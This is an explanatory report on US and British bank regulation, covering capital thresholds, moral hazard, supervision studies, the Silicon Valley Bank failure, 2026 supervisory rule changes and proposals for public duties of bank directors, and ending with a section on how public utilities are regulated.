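| $25m | $975m | $45m | 4.6% | Adequately capitalized (4% to 5%) | FDIC permission needed to take deposits through brokers |
| $35m | $965m | $35m | 3.6% | Undercapitalized (below 4%) | Plan to restore capital, limits on growth, no dividends |
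| $45m | $955m | $25m | 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalized (below 3%) | Forced share sale, new managers or similar steps |
| $52m | $948m | $18m | 1.9% | Critically undercapitalized (2% or less) | Receivership, normally within 90 days |

At the first warning, while the bank still has a reasonable amount of capital, the law restricts its use of deposit brokers, because a failing bank can grow quickly by offering high interest rates through them. Once its capital ratio drops below 4%, the bank has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and it needs approval to buy another company, open a branch or enter a new line of business. Below 3%, senior executives cannot get a bonus or a raise without the regulator's consent.

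In the last row, the bank still has $18 million more in assets than it owes. The law requires the regulator to act at this point because loans rarely sell for their book value in a hurried sale. If the FDIC sold everything for 5% less than book value, it would raise about $901 million, which is $29 million less than the bank owes its depositors. The regulator can try something other than receivership only if the FDIC agrees that the alternative would better protect the insurance fund.

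The table uses only the simplest ratio, capital divided by total assets. Most banks must also meet ratios that count risky loans more heavily than safe ones, and a bank's worst ratio determines its category.

### What the bank gets, and why it might gamble

In exchange for meeting these requirements, the bank can offer accounts that the federal government guarantees up to $250,000 per depositor. Those depositors have little reason to check whether the bank is sound, so it can borrow from them at low interest rates and in most years need not fear a run. It can also borrow from the Federal Reserve in an emergency.

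The guarantee also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear part of the loss. Suppose the bank in the last row, with $18 million of capital, can make a bet with an even chance of gaining $40 million or losing $60 million. The bet loses $10 million on average. If it succeeds, the shareholders' stake rises to $58 million. If it fails, their stake falls only to zero, because they don't have to cover the bank's debts. Their stake after the bet averages $29 million, $11 million more than they started with. The insurance fund covers the remaining $42 million of the loss when the bet fails, which costs it $21 million on average.

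At the start, when the bank had $70 million of capital, the same bet would have left shareholders with either $110 million or $10 million. The average, $60 million, is $10 million less than they already had, so they would have refused the bet. Capital rules discourage gambling by making shareholders bear more of the losses. Without insurance, depositors might also restrain the bank by demanding higher interest or withdrawing their money when they saw it taking such bets.

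There is evidence that banks respond to guarantees in roughly this way. German savings banks lost their government guarantees after a lawsuit in 2001. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2012) found that these banks then cut off their riskiest borrowers. Their average loan shrank by 17.5%, and a standard measure of their average borrower's financial health improved by 7.7%. These guarantees covered whole banks and were broader than American deposit insurance, so the effect of insurance alone could well be smaller.

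### What happened when the supervisors quit

It is hard to tell whether supervision makes banks safer, because supervisors spend the most time on banks that are already in trouble. A simple comparison might therefore suggest that supervision causes trouble. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) avoided this problem by using a chance event that resulted from office politics.

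In the early 1980s, regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised savings and loan associations, which mostly made home mortgages. In September 1983 the regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach. The relocation packages were poor, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they split almost 500 institutions across 550,000 square miles. Later in the crisis, three institutions per supervisor was considered normal.

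Because federally chartered institutions in the district still had to follow the same rules as those elsewhere, Kandrac and Schlusche could compare how much the district's institutions changed their behavior after the move with how much institutions in the rest of the country did. The share of assets in riskier property lending and investment rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the district, and the gap was over 7 points by the end of 1985. The district's institutions also grew 15% to 21% faster. Their reported capital ratios went up slightly, but only because they made more use of accounting devices. Without those, capital fell by about 1% of assets, when the average institution had very little to spare.

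The gap stopped widening once supervisors came back. In early 1986, the other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks of intensive work. Staff then took many more enforcement actions and sent over 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department.

The results barely change when Texas is left out, so its oil and property markets are unlikely to have caused the trouble. The results also appear in a comparison of Arkansas with Missouri, neighboring states where oil mattered little. The most convincing check is probably that commercial banks in the same district, which faced the same local economy but answered to other supervisors, showed no similar increase in risk.

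Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse in supervision caused about 24 extra failures and cost the insurance fund $5.4 billion. This rough estimate applies failure patterns from other districts to the extra risk in this one. Failures in the district also cost about 30 percentage points more as a share of the failed institution's assets, partly because insolvent institutions stayed open longer.

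Institutions with more capital increased their risky lending about as much as those with less, which does not fit well with the theory that the weakest would gamble most. Managers may simply have been taking advantage of kinds of lending that Congress had recently allowed and nobody was monitoring.

The study compares ordinary supervision with almost none, so it does not show how much a regulator would gain by adding a tenth examiner to a team of nine. But it suggests that judgment matters as well as rules. In that system, examiners mostly checked financial reports for technical violations, while supervisors assessed the quality of loans and managers and pressed boards to make changes. The resignations were concentrated among the supervisors, although the number of examinations also fell.

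### What extra attention buys

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser studied a smaller difference in supervision. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, whose boundaries still reflect the banking centers of 1913. Each district's staff pay special attention to its biggest banks. In 2014 the largest bank holding company in the St. Louis district had $26 billion in assets, while the largest in New York had $2.6 trillion. A company with $26 billion in assets was therefore a top priority in St. Louis but would have been a minor one in New York.

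Researchers studied confidential records of how supervisors spent their time between 2006 and 2014. They found that the top companies in each district, roughly the five largest, got more than twice as many hours as their size, complexity and other characteristics would predict. They then matched these companies with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts.

Bad loans made up a 15% to 25% smaller share of lending at the companies that got more attention from supervisors, and those companies' earnings were steadier, especially in downturns. A 20% increase in supervisory hours goes with an estimated 9% to 10% fall in earnings volatility, which reduces the risk of failure about as much as extra capital worth 1.5% to 2% of assets. The closely supervised companies were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly, which is evidence against the common complaint that supervision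 makes banks safer only by holding them back.

The study by Hirtle and colleagues is weaker evidence than the Dallas study. A bank that dominates its region might be safer for other reasons, such as having a valuable business to protect, and Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. They also cannot tell which of the supervisors' activities made the difference. The comparison excludes the very largest banks because no lower-ranked bank resembles them, so the study offers little evidence about supervising an industry's largest firms.

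### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology startups and their investors, had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10. Most of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, but the government guaranteed them all, which gives big depositors at other banks less reason to be careful.

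Prompt corrective action did nothing to prevent this, because the capital measure that triggers it left out the bank's unrealized losses on bonds. At the end of 2022, the bonds that the bank planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their book value, almost as much as its $16 billion of equity. But accounting rules did not count that loss against capital unless the bank sold the bonds, so officially the bank was still well capitalized.

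Supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) reported that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks. The dates show how slowly the warnings led to anything:

- In November 2021, examiners issued six findings on liquidity, including flaws in how the bank tested whether it could survive large withdrawals. Staff considered a downgrade but decided that they needed more support for it.
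- In May 2022, they issued three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit.
- In August 2022, they cut the bank's overall score from 2 to 3. Until 2021 its liquidity had scored 1, the best possible.
- On December 1, 2022, the bank's supervisors warned senior officials in a memo that clients had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year.
- In March 2023, the memorandum of understanding that was supposed to follow the downgrade was still a draft.

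Staff told the reviewers that policymakers had been pressing them since about 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting. The Federal Reserve's supervision staff also shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the Fed's internal watchdog, similarly found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth.

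A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) disagreed with this account, arguing that the examiners were assertive enough but focused on compliance and process when they should have focused on the bank's finances. The Federal Reserve's list of 31 findings partly supports this view. About half concerned computer systems, data security or outside vendors, and only one, from November 2022, concerned interest rates.

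The argument is weaker on liquidity. The November 2021 findings were also about process, because they covered how the bank planned for withdrawals rather than how much cash it held. But large withdrawals destroyed the bank 16 months later, so examiners had found the right weakness, and nobody made the bank fix it in time.

### The retreat from discretion, 2025 to 2026

Bank regulators have since relied mostly on the critics' account. On August 27, 2026, the OCC and FDIC issued a rule, effective November 2, that defines an "unsafe or unsound practice" for the first time. The rule's explanation in the Federal Register (2026) cites Silicon Valley Bank as a reason to focus on material financial risks.

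Some courts had used a standard from a 1966 congressional hearing, under which an imprudent practice could be unsafe if its "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. Under the new rule, an imprudent practice must be likely to do material harm to the bank's finances, pose a material risk of loss to the insurance fund, or have already done material harm. The standard for issuing a matter requiring attention (MRA) is similar, but Morgan Lewis' *OCC FDIC finalize new bank supervision standards* (2026) notes that examiners can also issue one for breaking a banking law. The rule also stops the FDIC from singling out "matters requiring board attention". The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

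Supporters of the change told the agencies that examiners had been making policy in private, one bank at a time, and that bank staff were spending more and more time on examiners' demands. Opponents replied that weak policies and procedures are often an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies answered that nobody had demonstrated this link and that it did not match their experience. Examiners can still suggest changes to a bank's procedures, but *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the rule leaves banks with more of the responsibility for managing risk.

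The agencies seem too confident about this. Poor planning preceded a financial disaster in at least one case, Silicon Valley Bank, and the Dallas study suggests that removing supervisors who exercise judgment can be very expensive. Neither proves the old standard was right, since examiners used it to produce many minor findings. But an examiner who has to show material harm may struggle to do so until late in a bank's decline, and the Federal Reserve's staff were delaying action to gather evidence even under the old, looser standard.

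A second rule, from April 2026, has a more political history. Since the 1990s, examiners had considered "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity would hurt a bank. Conservatives, gun sellers and cryptocurrency firms complained that officials used it to press banks into dropping lawful customers whom the officials disliked, a practice known as debanking. President Trump, who says large banks turned him away too, signed an executive order on debanking in August 2025.

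The OCC and FDIC may no longer criticize a bank for reputation risk. According to Compliance Alliance's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026), the term covers harm to public perception for reasons "not clearly and directly related" to the bank's financial or operational condition. The agencies also may not encourage a bank to close an account because of the customer's political or religious views, or solely because the customer's lawful business is politically unpopular.

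The agencies' best argument for the rule, in the Federal Register (2026), is that the OCC's ratings of reputation risk did not help predict which banks would fail once it took CAMELS scores into account. Supervisory warnings (MRAs) that mentioned reputation did not predict failure either. This is decent evidence that reputation risk was a poor predictor of failure, but not that the warnings had no effect, because if a warning persuaded a bank to give up a dangerous line of business, there would be no failure to predict. Still, a vague standard that officials applied in private was easy to abuse, and the agencies admit they could never explain clearly how a bank should measure the risk.

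Bank supervision has remained political since regulators gave up this power. Officials used to press banks to drop customers. In October 2026 the OCC published a review accusing all nine of the largest national banks of having policies that disadvantaged customers because of their views or lawful businesses, according to Newsroom America. Experts interviewed for Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) saw political motives in the review and said that reputation risk is real.

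## Do bank directors owe duties to the public?

Bank directors in the United States mostly do not owe duties to the public. They owe care and loyalty to the bank, much as other companies' directors do to their companies. The main difference is that federal officials can ban bank directors from the industry or sue them after a bank fails. In 2023 the FDIC proposed that boards should also consider the public's interests, but it dropped the plan in 2025. Legal scholars have designed stronger duties, and Britain has tried holding named executives responsible for particular parts of a bank.

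### The duties directors have now

The federal government charters national banks under the National Bank Act. *Federal Corporate Law and the Business of Banking* (Menand and Ricks 2021) counts 53 of the act's 119 sections as pure corporate law, on subjects such as electing directors and merging with other banks. But the act has no provision on whether directors should consider the interests of anyone besides shareholders. Courts have filled the gap by borrowing fiduciary duties from the law of the state where the bank has its headquarters.

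The act protects directors from their shareholders to an unusual degree, since shareholders have no statutory right to remove them before their terms end. In principle this gives a board some room to put the public first, but most banks belong entirely to a holding company, which can elect different directors when the terms end.

Under one old provision of the act, directors who knowingly let the bank violate the act are personally liable for the losses of the bank, its shareholders "or any other person". An outsider can therefore sometimes sue, but only over a knowing violation of the act, not over a reckless loan that stays within the legal limits.

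Menand and Ricks note that most suits against national bank directors for breach of fiduciary duty come from the receivers of failed banks. The FDIC, as receiver, takes over the bank's legal claims. Federal law lets it sue directors personally for gross negligence, and for ordinary negligence where state law allows it. In January 2025 the FDIC sued 17 former directors and officers of Silicon Valley Bank, alleging that they had grossly mismanaged the bank's interest-rate risk and let the bank pay its parent company a dividend of about $294 million a few months before it failed.

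Any money from such a suit goes to the failed bank's creditors, including the insurance fund. Bank directors face a claim on behalf of people other than shareholders. But the damages depend on what the bank lost. If its collapse causes a recession, the people who lose their jobs have no claim against the board.

### The power to remove bankers

Regulators can also remove directors and executives, on the grounds described in the previous section. This power grew out of frustration with banks that ignored their supervisors. Lin and Menand (2022), in *The Banker Removal Power*, trace it to 1891, when 25 national banks failed. A Senate committee found that the president of one of them, Maverick National Bank, had lent himself $1.3 million when the bank's capital was $400,000. The Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the OCC, had repeatedly told the bank to reduce such loans, but its executives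 ignored him. His only recourse was to sue to revoke the bank's charter, which would also have hurt depositors and innocent shareholders.

The Comptroller asked instead for the power to remove individuals. Congress gave that power to the Federal Reserve in 1933, after thousands more banks had failed. Congress limited removal to cases of dishonesty in 1966, lifted that limit in 1978 and expanded the power again in 1989.

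Lin and Menand argue that Congress wanted to treat bankers as fiduciaries for the public. Congress may have intended this, but harm to the wider public is not a legal ground for regulators to act against a director. For example, they have no grounds to act against a director whose lawful strategy makes the bank richer but the financial system more fragile.

The Federal Reserve has also made little use of its removal power against senior people. Between 1989 and 2019 it averaged 7.2 removal actions a year, and 91% of its orders banned people who no longer worked at a bank, including a teller who had stolen $21,200. In the first five years, more than 75% of its domestic orders were against presidents, chief executives, chairmen and directors, but in the last five, 72% were against low- and mid-level employees whose banks had already fired them. The Federal Reserve acted over poor oversight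 or reckless management in only three cases, two of which concerned managers who had supervised the same rogue trader. It removed no top executive of a major bank over the 2008 crisis.

These figures leave out the OCC and the FDIC, which have the same power. The OCC has used it against at least one very senior banker. In January 2020 John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, accepted a lifetime ban and a $17.5 million fine over the bank's fake-account scandal. He had resigned more than three years earlier, so the ban did not change who ran the bank.

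Lin and Menand think the statute is partly to blame. It sets one standard of guilt for everyone from the teller to the chairman, but the leaders of a huge bank oversee others and rarely commit misconduct themselves. Lin and Menand want Congress to make failure of oversight an explicit ground for removal. They also suggest shorter or narrower bans for lesser failings, which might make regulators more willing to act.

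### The FDIC's 2023 proposal

The most direct attempt to have American bank directors consider the public's interests came in October 2023, seven months after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The FDIC's *Guidelines Establishing Standards for Corporate Governance and Risk Management for Covered Institutions* (2023) would have given each director a duty to safeguard the bank's interests and to confirm that it operated safely and legally. It also stated that the board "should consider the interests of all its stakeholders". The FDIC counted the public among them, along with the bank's regulators, customers, depositors, other creditors and shareholders.

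The FDIC reasoned that bad governance makes failure more likely and that a failure hurts all of these groups. But it did not rank the groups in the text or explain what a board should do when their interests conflict. Suppose a new strategy would raise profits but make the bank somewhat more likely to collapse. A board that discussed the depositors and the public for ten minutes, then chose the strategy anyway, would arguably have considered their interests.

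The sanction was indirect too. If a bank fell short of the guidelines, the FDIC could choose whether to require a plan to fix the problem. The FDIC would have to order a correction only if the bank failed to submit or carry out an acceptable plan, and it could then restrict the bank's growth or require more capital. The guidelines also warned that directors who neglected their duties could be removed, fined or sued, but those penalties came from existing law.

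The proposal covered only banks that the FDIC itself supervises and that had at least $10 billion in assets, of which there were 57 in March 2023. The largest American banks mostly have national charters, and the OCC had no matching proposal. The FDIC's version therefore fails the first condition of the three-part test, because competing national banks could have continued to disregard the public.

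The sentence about stakeholders was a small part of a long document. The proposed guidelines also called for a majority of independent directors, a risk committee that met at least quarterly, a code of ethics, training for directors and annual self-assessments. They encouraged boards to consider diversity, including racial and gender diversity, when choosing members. Two of the FDIC's five board members voted against the proposal, including Travis Hill, who became acting chairman in January 2025.

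The FDIC's board withdrew the proposal on March 3, 2025 (FDIC 2025). In *Withdrawal of Proposed Rules*, the agency's acting general counsel, Reed (2025), called the standards too prescriptive and too focused on process, and argued that they confused the board's job with management's, created unworkable expectations and in some areas conflicted with state law. ICBA (2025), the trade association for community banks, welcomed the withdrawal. It had objected to new diversity and independence requirements for boards and to the use of large-bank standards for community banks.

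ICBA's second complaint seems overstated, because the FDIC counted banks with less than $10 billion in assets as community banks. However, the agency reserved the right to apply the guidelines to a smaller bank that it considered complex or risky.

The conflict with state law is more serious. Reed did not name the areas of conflict, but the sentence about stakeholders is an obvious candidate. Pennsylvania lets directors consider employees, customers, creditors and communities, but a director under a rule like Delaware's would have faced a federal recommendation that conflicted with what a state court expected. The guidelines mostly used the word "should", which did little to settle which took priority.

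### A bet that is good for shareholders and bad for everyone else

Scholars who want bank directors to have public duties usually start from the point that the public can lose much more than shareholders when a big bank fails. In a hypothetical case, a large bank is considering a venture with a 90% chance of earning its shareholders $2 billion and a 10% chance of destroying the bank, which would cost the shareholders $5 billion and the public $50 billion in lost jobs, savings and output.

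For the shareholders, the venture is worth 0.9 × $2 billion − 0.1 × $5 billion, or $1.3 billion on average. The public's expected loss is 0.1 × $50 billion, or $5 billion. Taking everyone together, the venture is worth −$3.7 billion. The answer changes with the chance of failure:

| Chance of failure | Average value to shareholders | Average value to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +$1.86 billion | +$0.86 billion |
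| 10% | +$1.3 billion | −$3.7 billion |
| 25% | +$0.25 billion | −$12.25 billion |
| 30% | −$0.1 billion | −$15.1 billion |

A board that considers only its shareholders should accept up to about a 29% chance of failure, compared with about 3.5% for a board that counts everyone's losses. When the chance of failure is between those figures, directors who do what their shareholders want will make the country poorer.

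Schwarcz argues in *Misalignment* (2016) that most reforms after the 2008 crisis missed this point. Regulators tried to tie executives' pay to investors' long-term interests, assuming that investors would oppose excessive risk. But the investors in the example want the bank to go ahead, so aligning executives with them would make the venture more likely. Banks' risk committees don't solve the problem either. The Federal Reserve's rules require them to consider risks to the firm, and a committee member who voted to protect the public at the investors' expense might breach state law.

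In *Too Big to Fool*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Schwarcz goes further, arguing that expecting a government bailout does not cause banks to take excessive risks, because executives whose bank needs one will probably lose their jobs and reputations and so have little reason to count on it. This claim is too strong, since the German savings banks in the previous section became more careful after losing their guarantees. But Schwarcz's main argument doesn't depend on it, because the venture in the example appeals to shareholders even without a bailout.

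John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon (2014), in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, argue that many shareholders would prefer more caution, because a financial crisis would hurt the other companies they own. In the example, the bank's shareholders would be better off without the venture if the bank's collapse would cost them more than $13 billion on their other investments. Armour and Gordon would therefore weaken the business judgment rule for directors of systemically important firms, meaning those whose failure could bring down others. They would cap each director's liability based on the director's income. Their proposal is close to the theory that Vice Chancellor Laster rejected in the Meta case, so it would probably need a new statute or a change in Delaware case law.

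Daniel Tarullo, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, raised similar ideas in a June 2014 speech to law professors. He discussed changing executives' incentives, restricting dividends in some circumstances, reforming how boards make decisions and amending directors' fiduciary duties to reflect the safety of the financial system. In 2017 Saule Omarova, a law professor, proposed giving the government a "golden share" in every systemically important banking group. The share would carry special rights of control and a seat on the board. Omarova's plan would change the board's membership, but the other directors could keep their old duties and outvote the government's director. The plan could also embarrass the government, which might later have to punish a decision its own director had helped make.

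### Schwarcz's public governance duty

Schwarcz proposes a public governance duty, under which senior managers would keep their duties to investors but would also have a duty not to take excessive risks that could systemically harm the public. Schwarcz drafted a model statute, the Public Governance Duty Act, which would cover the directors of any firm the government has designated as systemically important. Schwarcz limits the argument to financial firms.

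The duty applies only to risks that could reasonably cause the firm to fail. Before taking such a risk, a director must weigh its costs and benefits, including potential systemic harm to the public, and conclude on that basis that the firm should go ahead. Directors can do this in either of two ways. They can use their ordinary judgment, or they can follow a formula that compares two amounts:

- Expected value to investors = (chance of success × gain) − (chance of failure × loss)
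- Expected public cost = chance of failure × chance that this failure brings down the firm × public cost if the firm fails

The project passes if its expected value to investors is considerably larger than its expected cost to the public. In Schwarcz's example, a project has an 80% chance of earning $50 million and a 20% chance of losing $20 million, so it is worth $36 million to investors. If the project fails, there is a 10% chance that the firm fails too, at a public cost of $500 million. The expected public cost is 0.2 × 0.1 × $500 million, or $10 million, so the project can proceed. If the firm's collapse would cost the public $1.5 billion, the expected cost rises to $30 million, which is still less than $36 million, but the margin may be too small.

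The managers can estimate most of these numbers better than anyone outside the firm. The exception is the public cost of the firm's failure, which Schwarcz would have the government estimate, perhaps from the likely price of a bailout. The result depends heavily on the method. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed in 1998, J.P. Morgan's analysts put the cost to its larger bank creditors at $500 million to $700 million each. One estimate of the cost of the 2008 crisis to the United States is more than $15.5 trillion. With that figure in the formula, the expected public cost of Schwarcz's $36 million project would be $310 billion. Schwarcz reasonably rejects so large a number, because no single firm's failure causes a whole crisis. Still, the official who picks the number largely decides which projects pass, which makes the duty look much like ordinary regulation.

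A director who breached the duty would owe up to $250,000 for each such risk, and insurance could cover no more than 90% of it. Both figures are suggestions. A government agency could enforce the duty, as could any private person suing in the agency's name. The private plaintiff would first file the complaint in secret, and the agency would have 60 days to decide whether to take over the case. The plaintiff would get 15% to 30% of the proceeds if the agency took over, and could otherwise continue alone and keep everything. Employees would have the right to report violations. Directors would be required to report them, and a director who willfully failed to do so would face a penalty of up to $20,000.

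On paper, this is the first American proposal discussed so far that meets all three conditions for joining the two routes to restraint, at least among firms the government designates. The duty would bind all of those firms, change what their directors must consider, and carry penalties for a breach.

However, the punishment looks much too small. An executive who owns 0.1% of the bank in the earlier example would gain $1.3 million on average from the venture. Even if the executive were sure to be fined $250,000 and had no insurance, they would still be more than $1 million ahead on average. The fear of a public lawsuit might deter executives more than the fine.

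### Is the standard too vague, and would it make boards timid?

A duty to "the public" is vague, and directors who must serve everybody can justify almost any decision. In *Regulating Corporate Governance in the Public Interest*, Schwarcz accepts this general objection and concedes that managers could not function if they had to consider every small harm their firm might cause. The public governance duty avoids much of the problem because it covers only one kind of harm, and only when a decision could destroy the firm. The formula narrows the duty further, but the statute lets directors use their own judgment instead, which brings back much of the vagueness.

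Hindsight is another worry, because a gamble with a 1% chance of disaster can look reckless to a judge who knows that it ended in collapse. Law professors Christine Hurt and Robert Miller have separately argued against weakening the business judgment rule for financial firms that take big risks. They doubt that courts can judge such decisions well and think that shareholders who dislike a firm's risks should invest elsewhere. Schwarcz replies that the public cannot protect itself by selling shares. Under the model statute, a court would look at the risk as it appeared when the director took it. Directors could still rely on the business judgment rule if they had used "at least slight care" or followed the formula in good faith.

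This reply protects honest directors, but it means the duty would often miss boards that considered the public and took the risk anyway. The directors in the $50 billion example could commission a report on the systemic risk, discuss it seriously and then approve the venture because they were optimistic. They would very likely escape liability because they had used more than slight care. The duty would still catch boards that never thought about the public.

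Critics also fear that good people will refuse to serve as directors, or will serve and reject risks worth taking. Schwarcz responds with the cap, the insurance and the business judgment rule. These protections are in tension with deterrence, because they reassure reckless directors as well as cautious ones. Schwarcz thinks the duty would gradually change what directors regard as their job, even where nobody enforced it. That is possible. Schwarcz saw the opposite pressure while advising a bank, when colleagues pushed the senior manager of its risk committee to favor profit over caution. A legal duty might give a manager in that position grounds to resist.

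Schwarcz also expects the duty to work better than detailed rules for new financial products, because managers learn about these products before regulators do. But managers also have the most to gain from them, and regulators may not discover a breach of the duty until the firm fails. The rewards for whistleblowers are meant to bring breaches to light sooner. Lin and Menand agree that neither detailed rules nor accountability to shareholders can control bank risk, but conclude that regulators need no new duty. They argue that a believable threat of removal would make executives care about the public, and that Congress has already passed a law allowing regulators to remove them.

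Iceland and the European Union have each written something like a public duty into law. According to Schwarcz, an Icelandic statute appears to require managers of at least some important financial firms to run them in the interests of both shareholders and the entire national economy. Under a European Union directive, banks' governing bodies must likewise take account of the public interest. Neither example shows whether directors behave differently because of these laws.

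### When bankers' own wealth is at risk

The evidence on personal liability is better, though it concerns debts to a bank's creditors, not duties to the public. Until 1933, shareholders of a failed national bank could lose their investment and also have to pay up to the face value of their shares. Bank managers usually owned shares, so they could lose their household savings if the bank failed.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) uses a change in marriage law to study how the amount bankers personally stood to lose affected New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Under the old law, a wife's movable property generally passed to her husband when they married, so his creditors could take it. New state laws let wives keep their property separate. Because the protection applied to couples who married after the change, two bankers in similar positions could have very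 different amounts at stake, depending on when they married.

Banks with protected managers borrowed more relative to their capital and were more likely to break lending rules and to keep extending loans to borrowers who could not repay. During the long depression that began in 1873, these banks lost more capital and deposits than the others.

Bankers who married later were presumably younger on average, and younger bankers might be bolder anyway. But the effect was strongest where the wife was wealthy compared with her husband, as one would expect if the protection itself caused it. The study is also relevant to the fear of timid boards. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran found no sign that counties gained more capital investment when their bankers had less to lose, so the extra risk did not obviously help the local economy.

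This does not support a $250,000 fine. The New England bankers could lose much of what their families owned, had no liability insurance, and could be held liable to creditors without proof that they had been careless. A modern duty with a cap, insurance and a generous defense would put far less pressure on a director.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Britain took a different approach after 2008, when the government had to rescue several of its largest banks. HBOS, a huge mortgage lender, nearly collapsed, and regulators punished only one of its executives. A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, was meant to make both excuses harder to use.

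Each senior executive needs a regulator's approval and a written statement of his or her responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in an area the executive is responsible for, regulators can punish the executive for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally required executives to prove that they had taken such steps, but the government dropped that requirement before the regime began, so regulators must prove the failure.

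The regime does not give executives a general duty to the public, and the regulators have punished few people under it. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, formerly the chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a botched computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. TSB had already paid £48.65 million. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on Staley for misleading regulators about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and set a fine of about £1.1 million. These cases show that regulators can punish a chief executive, but none of the penalties was for taking risks that threatened a bank's survival.

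Parliament created a separate crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for senior managers whose decisions cause a bank to fail. Prosecutors must show that the manager knew the decision might cause the bank to fail, that it did, and that the manager's conduct fell far below what one could reasonably expect of someone in that job. A manager who knew of the danger and failed to stop colleagues can also be guilty.

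No prosecution under this law is publicly known. Britain has had few bank failures since 2016, so there has been little opportunity to bring one. The best-known failure is the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank, which the Bank of England sold to HSBC for £1 in March 2023, and its trouble came from its American parent. Even after a domestic collapse, prosecutors would struggle to prove that one person's decision caused it, since big banks usually fail because of many decisions over several years.

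The regime may still have changed behavior without many punishments. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, about 95% of firms said it had a positive effect on how individuals behaved. This is weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own supervisor, but it fits with what the regime requires, since an executive whose name is on a document has a reason to ask questions before something goes wrong.

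In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed changes intended to halve the regime's burden on firms. The changes would require advance approval for fewer roles and remove the rules for less senior staff from statute so that regulators could simplify them. Much of the industry's complaint had been about paperwork and slow approvals.

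## What do public utilities owe the public, and whom do their boards serve?

A public utility is a private company that supplies an essential service, such as electricity or water, under special duties to the public. In the United States, a state usually gives the company an exclusive franchise, the sole right to serve a territory. In return, the company must serve everyone there who asks and pays, treat similar customers alike, and charge prices that a state commission considers "just and reasonable". But shareholders still elect the board, and the directors owe them much the same duties as any other company's directors owe its shareholders. England and Wales have been trying since 2019 to write a broader purpose into water companies' licenses, with disappointing results so far.

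### Where the bargain comes from

Utility law predates electricity. It has covered railroads, telephones, banks, wharves, slaughterhouses, grain elevators and blacksmiths who shod horses (Sitaraman, *AI as a Public Utility*, 2026). One of the basic duties it imposes is common carriage, which requires a railroad, for example, to carry anyone's goods on the same terms.

The leading American constitutional case on what public utilities owe the public, *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), concerned grain warehouses in Chicago. In the early 1870s nine firms controlled the big warehouses and agreed with each other on prices. Much of the Midwest's grain had to pass through them on its way east, so farmers and merchants had little choice but to pay. An Illinois law of 1871 capped the prices and required each operator to get a license. Ira Munn and George Scott ran their warehouse without a license and charged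 more than the cap, and a local court fined them $100. The US Supreme Court upheld the law. Chief Justice Morrison Waite reasoned that property becomes "clothed with a public interest" when its use affects the whole community, and that its owner must then accept public control.

Waite added that anyone who feared abuse by the legislature should turn to the voters, not the courts. Later courts gave investors more protection. Under *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), a utility's investors should be able to earn about as much as they could from other businesses with similar risks. The Supreme Court also stopped reserving price control for a special class of business when, in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), it let a state set the price of milk although dairies were not monopolies.

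The Illinois law controlled whether Munn and Scott could operate and what they could charge, but left them free to run the warehouse for their own profit. American utility regulation has mostly divided control the same way.

### Who keeps a saving of $50 million?

Most American commissions set a utility's prices so that it can expect to collect a certain revenue each year:

revenue = operating costs + (allowed return × capital invested)

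Operating costs include fuel, wages, repairs, taxes and depreciation. Capital invested is the money investors have put into power plants, pipes and wires and have not yet recovered through prices. The commission sets the allowed return.

Suppose an electric company has $4 billion of capital and operating costs of $600 million, and the commission allows a return of 8%. Investors should get 0.08 × $4 billion, or $320 million, so the company needs revenue of $920 million. If it expects to sell 9.2 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price will be 10 cents.

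The managers then find a way to cut operating costs by $50 million a year. Prices don't change until the commission's next review, so investors keep the money at first:

| | Before the saving | After the saving, at old prices | After the price review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | $600m | $550m | $550m |
| Revenue from customers | $920m | $920m | $870m |
| Left for investors | $320m | $370m | $320m |
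| Return on capital | 8% | 9.25% | 8% |

If the review comes three years later, investors will have gained $150 million. Customers then gain $50 million a year for as long as the saving lasts. Investors likewise bear an unexpected cost until the review, and customers pay it afterwards unless the commission decides the company spent the money imprudently.

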